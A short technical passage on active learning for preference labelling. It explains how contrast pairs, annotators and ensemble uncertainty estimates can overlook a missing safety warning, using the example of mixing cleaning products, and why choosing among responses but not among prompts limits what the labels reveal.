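The largest reductions in labels depend on someone or something pointing out the difference that matters. A designer has to think of toxic gas before writing contrast pairs about it. An annotator who doesn't know that two products react with each other won't notice that the warning is missing, or mention it when giving reasons.

Uncertainty estimates are supposed to cover what designers overlook, but they can miss it too because, like the pessimistic penalty, they depend on the model's features. In the method that Asghari and colleagues tested, all 100 networks use the same final features, so a pair looks uninformative if the warning barely changes those features. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

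The algorithm also chooses among responses but not among prompts. If one prompt in 2,500 is about mixing cleaning products, 20,000 labels include about eight such prompts. For each one, the algorithm picks a pair from 16 responses. If all 16 warn against mixing the products, comparing any two of them won't show what people think of leaving the warning out.
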